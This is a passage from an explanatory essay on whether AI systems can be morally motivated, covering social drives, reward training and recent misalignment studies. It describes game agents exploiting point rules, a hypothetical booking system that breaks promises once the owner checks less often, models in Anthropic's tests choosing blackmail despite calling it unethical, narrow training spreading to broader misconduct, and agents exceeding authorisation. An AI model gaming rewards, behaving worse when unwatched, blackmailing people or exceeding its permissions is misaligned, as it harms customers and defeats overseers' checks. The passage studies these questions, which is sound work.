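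Bostrom had already argued, similarly, that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully comprehends them, a superb planner might lack some faculty needed to comprehend them fully. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. We may well call him irrational, but he could be very good at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

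### Social drives and a good upbringing

Some AI safety researchers think that raising an AGI in a loving family, as people new to the subject often suggest, would not give it a motive to act morally. They think a child's moral development depends on both what happens to her and the innate social drives that make it matter to her. A mother's frown changes what her daughter does because the girl already wants her mother's approval. A machine without any such drive could learn exactly which acts lead to frowns without caring about the frowns.

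People have occasionally raised wolves and chimpanzees at home with plenty of affection and clear rules, and some of these experiments ended in terrible injuries. The animals were brought up much like children but had different drives. This shows that a good home isn't enough for every kind of learner. It is weaker evidence about an AGI, because a chimpanzee may bite partly because it doesn't understand what people expect, while an AGI would understand this very well.

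These researchers propose identifying the brain circuits that produce human social drives and building something similar into a machine. Developers could then try to leave out the nastier drives, such as jealousy, but nobody knows how separable the drives are. A sense of fairness might grow out of the same reactions as jealousy, so a machine without jealousy might also not care about unfairness, such as one mechanic getting all the Saturday shifts.

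Even the right drives wouldn't be enough without the right experience. People in slaveholding towns had ordinary human drives, and many learned to sympathize only with people like themselves. An AGI's experience would also be unlike any child's, so developers couldn't assume that humanlike drives would produce humanlike results.

The evidence on children fits this view reasonably well, and even Railton thinks they start out trusting and cooperative. Children may get much of their motivation from drives like these and learn most of the content of moral norms from experience.

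### Reward as a substitute

Developers can already use reinforcement learning scores in place of drives. Dung thinks the scoring rule determines a system's final goals, in a loose sense of "goal" that just describes patterns in behaviour. He adds that developers can train a system to excel at almost any scoring rule. Programs that play video games have found ways to collect points forever by moving in circles instead of playing the game as their developers intended. The orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect such skill in pursuit of a silly goal.

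Games are a narrow case, and Dung leaves open whether every scoring rule could produce a system that copes with a wide range of real problems. He also notes that a system's goals are harder to identify if it didn't learn from scores. Language models are hard to classify because they learn mostly by predicting text and only afterwards from scores.

Another weakness of rewards as a source of moral motivation is that different motives can earn the same score. Suppose the booking system gains 3 points whenever it breaks a promise and loses 10 if the owner finds out. During training the owner rings every customer and discovers every broken promise, so each one scores 3 − 10 = −7. A system that cares about the customers and one that cares only about points will both keep their promises, so their behaviour in training won't reveal the difference. Later the owner gets busy and rings only one customer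 in five. A broken promise now earns an average of 3 − (0.2 × 10) = 1 point, so the system that cares only about points starts breaking promises.

Bostrom warns that a machine which behaves well only as a means to another goal will stop as soon as bad behaviour serves that goal better, and that it may give no sign of this beforehand.

But training on rewards doesn't have to produce a system that wants rewards. A child does things to get her mother's smile because she wants it, whereas a high score during training changes a language model's parameters whether or not the model wants high scores or knows it is getting them. Training could produce a system that gives weight to the customers themselves, as the agents trained on Overcooked recordings did with other players. Rewards might give a machine a moral motive, but a good score doesn't show that they have.

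### Models that go ahead anyway

In Anthropic's 2025 experiments on what it calls agentic misalignment, some models acknowledged that an act would be unethical and did it anyway. These models look like amoralists, or like people who know better and give in to temptation. The blackmail test in the company's later emotion study was similar to these experiments.

The models may have known the norm and wanted something else more, which is the obvious explanation, or they may have made a bad judgement that their task was important enough to justify breaking it. A person can admit that an act breaks a norm and still think it right on balance. If Ruth lies to a violent man about where his wife is, she may say "I know this is a lie" without any weakness of will. Researchers could try to tell the two explanations apart by asking the model what it ought to do all things considered, and by checking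 whether a good argument against its excuse changes what it does.

The model's acknowledgement that the action was wrong might also have had no effect on its decision. Characters in novels often say that what they are about to do is wrong, and a model trained on many novels could produce the same statement because it fits the scene. Likewise, the reasons a model gives for a verdict may not be what produced it.

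The test scenario may cause some of the bad behavior. A test that gives a model a threat to its existence, a guilty secret and little else to work with resembles the start of a thriller, and the model may continue it as one. The model may also suspect that nobody in the scenario is real. Even so, a model that behaves badly whenever it thinks it is in a story isn't safe to put in charge of a mailbox, because it may mistake a real situation for a story. Researchers could measure how much the scenario matters by making the secret less convenient to use, or by giving the model an honest way to object and seeing whether it does.

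Betley and colleagues found that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can produce many other kinds of misconduct. For example, a shop's system trained only to pad invoices might begin lying to customers about everything. This suggests that a model's good habits are connected, so that developers can't remove one without affecting the others. The finding partly supports Railton, who thinks that ethical responsiveness is deeply embedded. But he also predicts that removing it would damage the model's other abilities. If the misbehaving model could still solve problems as well as before, that would be evidence against a common basis for ethical responsiveness and those abilities.

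The finding also leaves open what the training changed. Researchers could ask the altered model whether padding an invoice is wrong. If it answers yes but pads the invoice anyway, the training more likely changed its motivation. If it now answers that padding invoices is fine, the training may have damaged its judgement, or at least changed the answers it gives.

During 2026 developers also reported several incidents in which AI agents did more than people had authorised. Some incidents of this kind affect real systems and real people, so nobody can dismiss them as artefacts of an invented story. But they can be harder to interpret, because an agent that goes beyond its instructions may have ignored a limit it understood or misunderstood where the limit was.

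None of these models behaves much like a paperclip maximiser, which would pursue the same goal however anyone described the situation. The models Libert and colleagues tested could change their decisions when only the wording changed. A model like that seems to have many weak motives, and small details of the situation affect which one it acts on. Such a model is less frightening than one with a single-minded desire for paperclips, but it is not much use to a customer who needs his bike by Friday. He needs a system that will treat the promise as a reason on Friday as well as on Tuesday, even when the owner has stopped ringing round to check.
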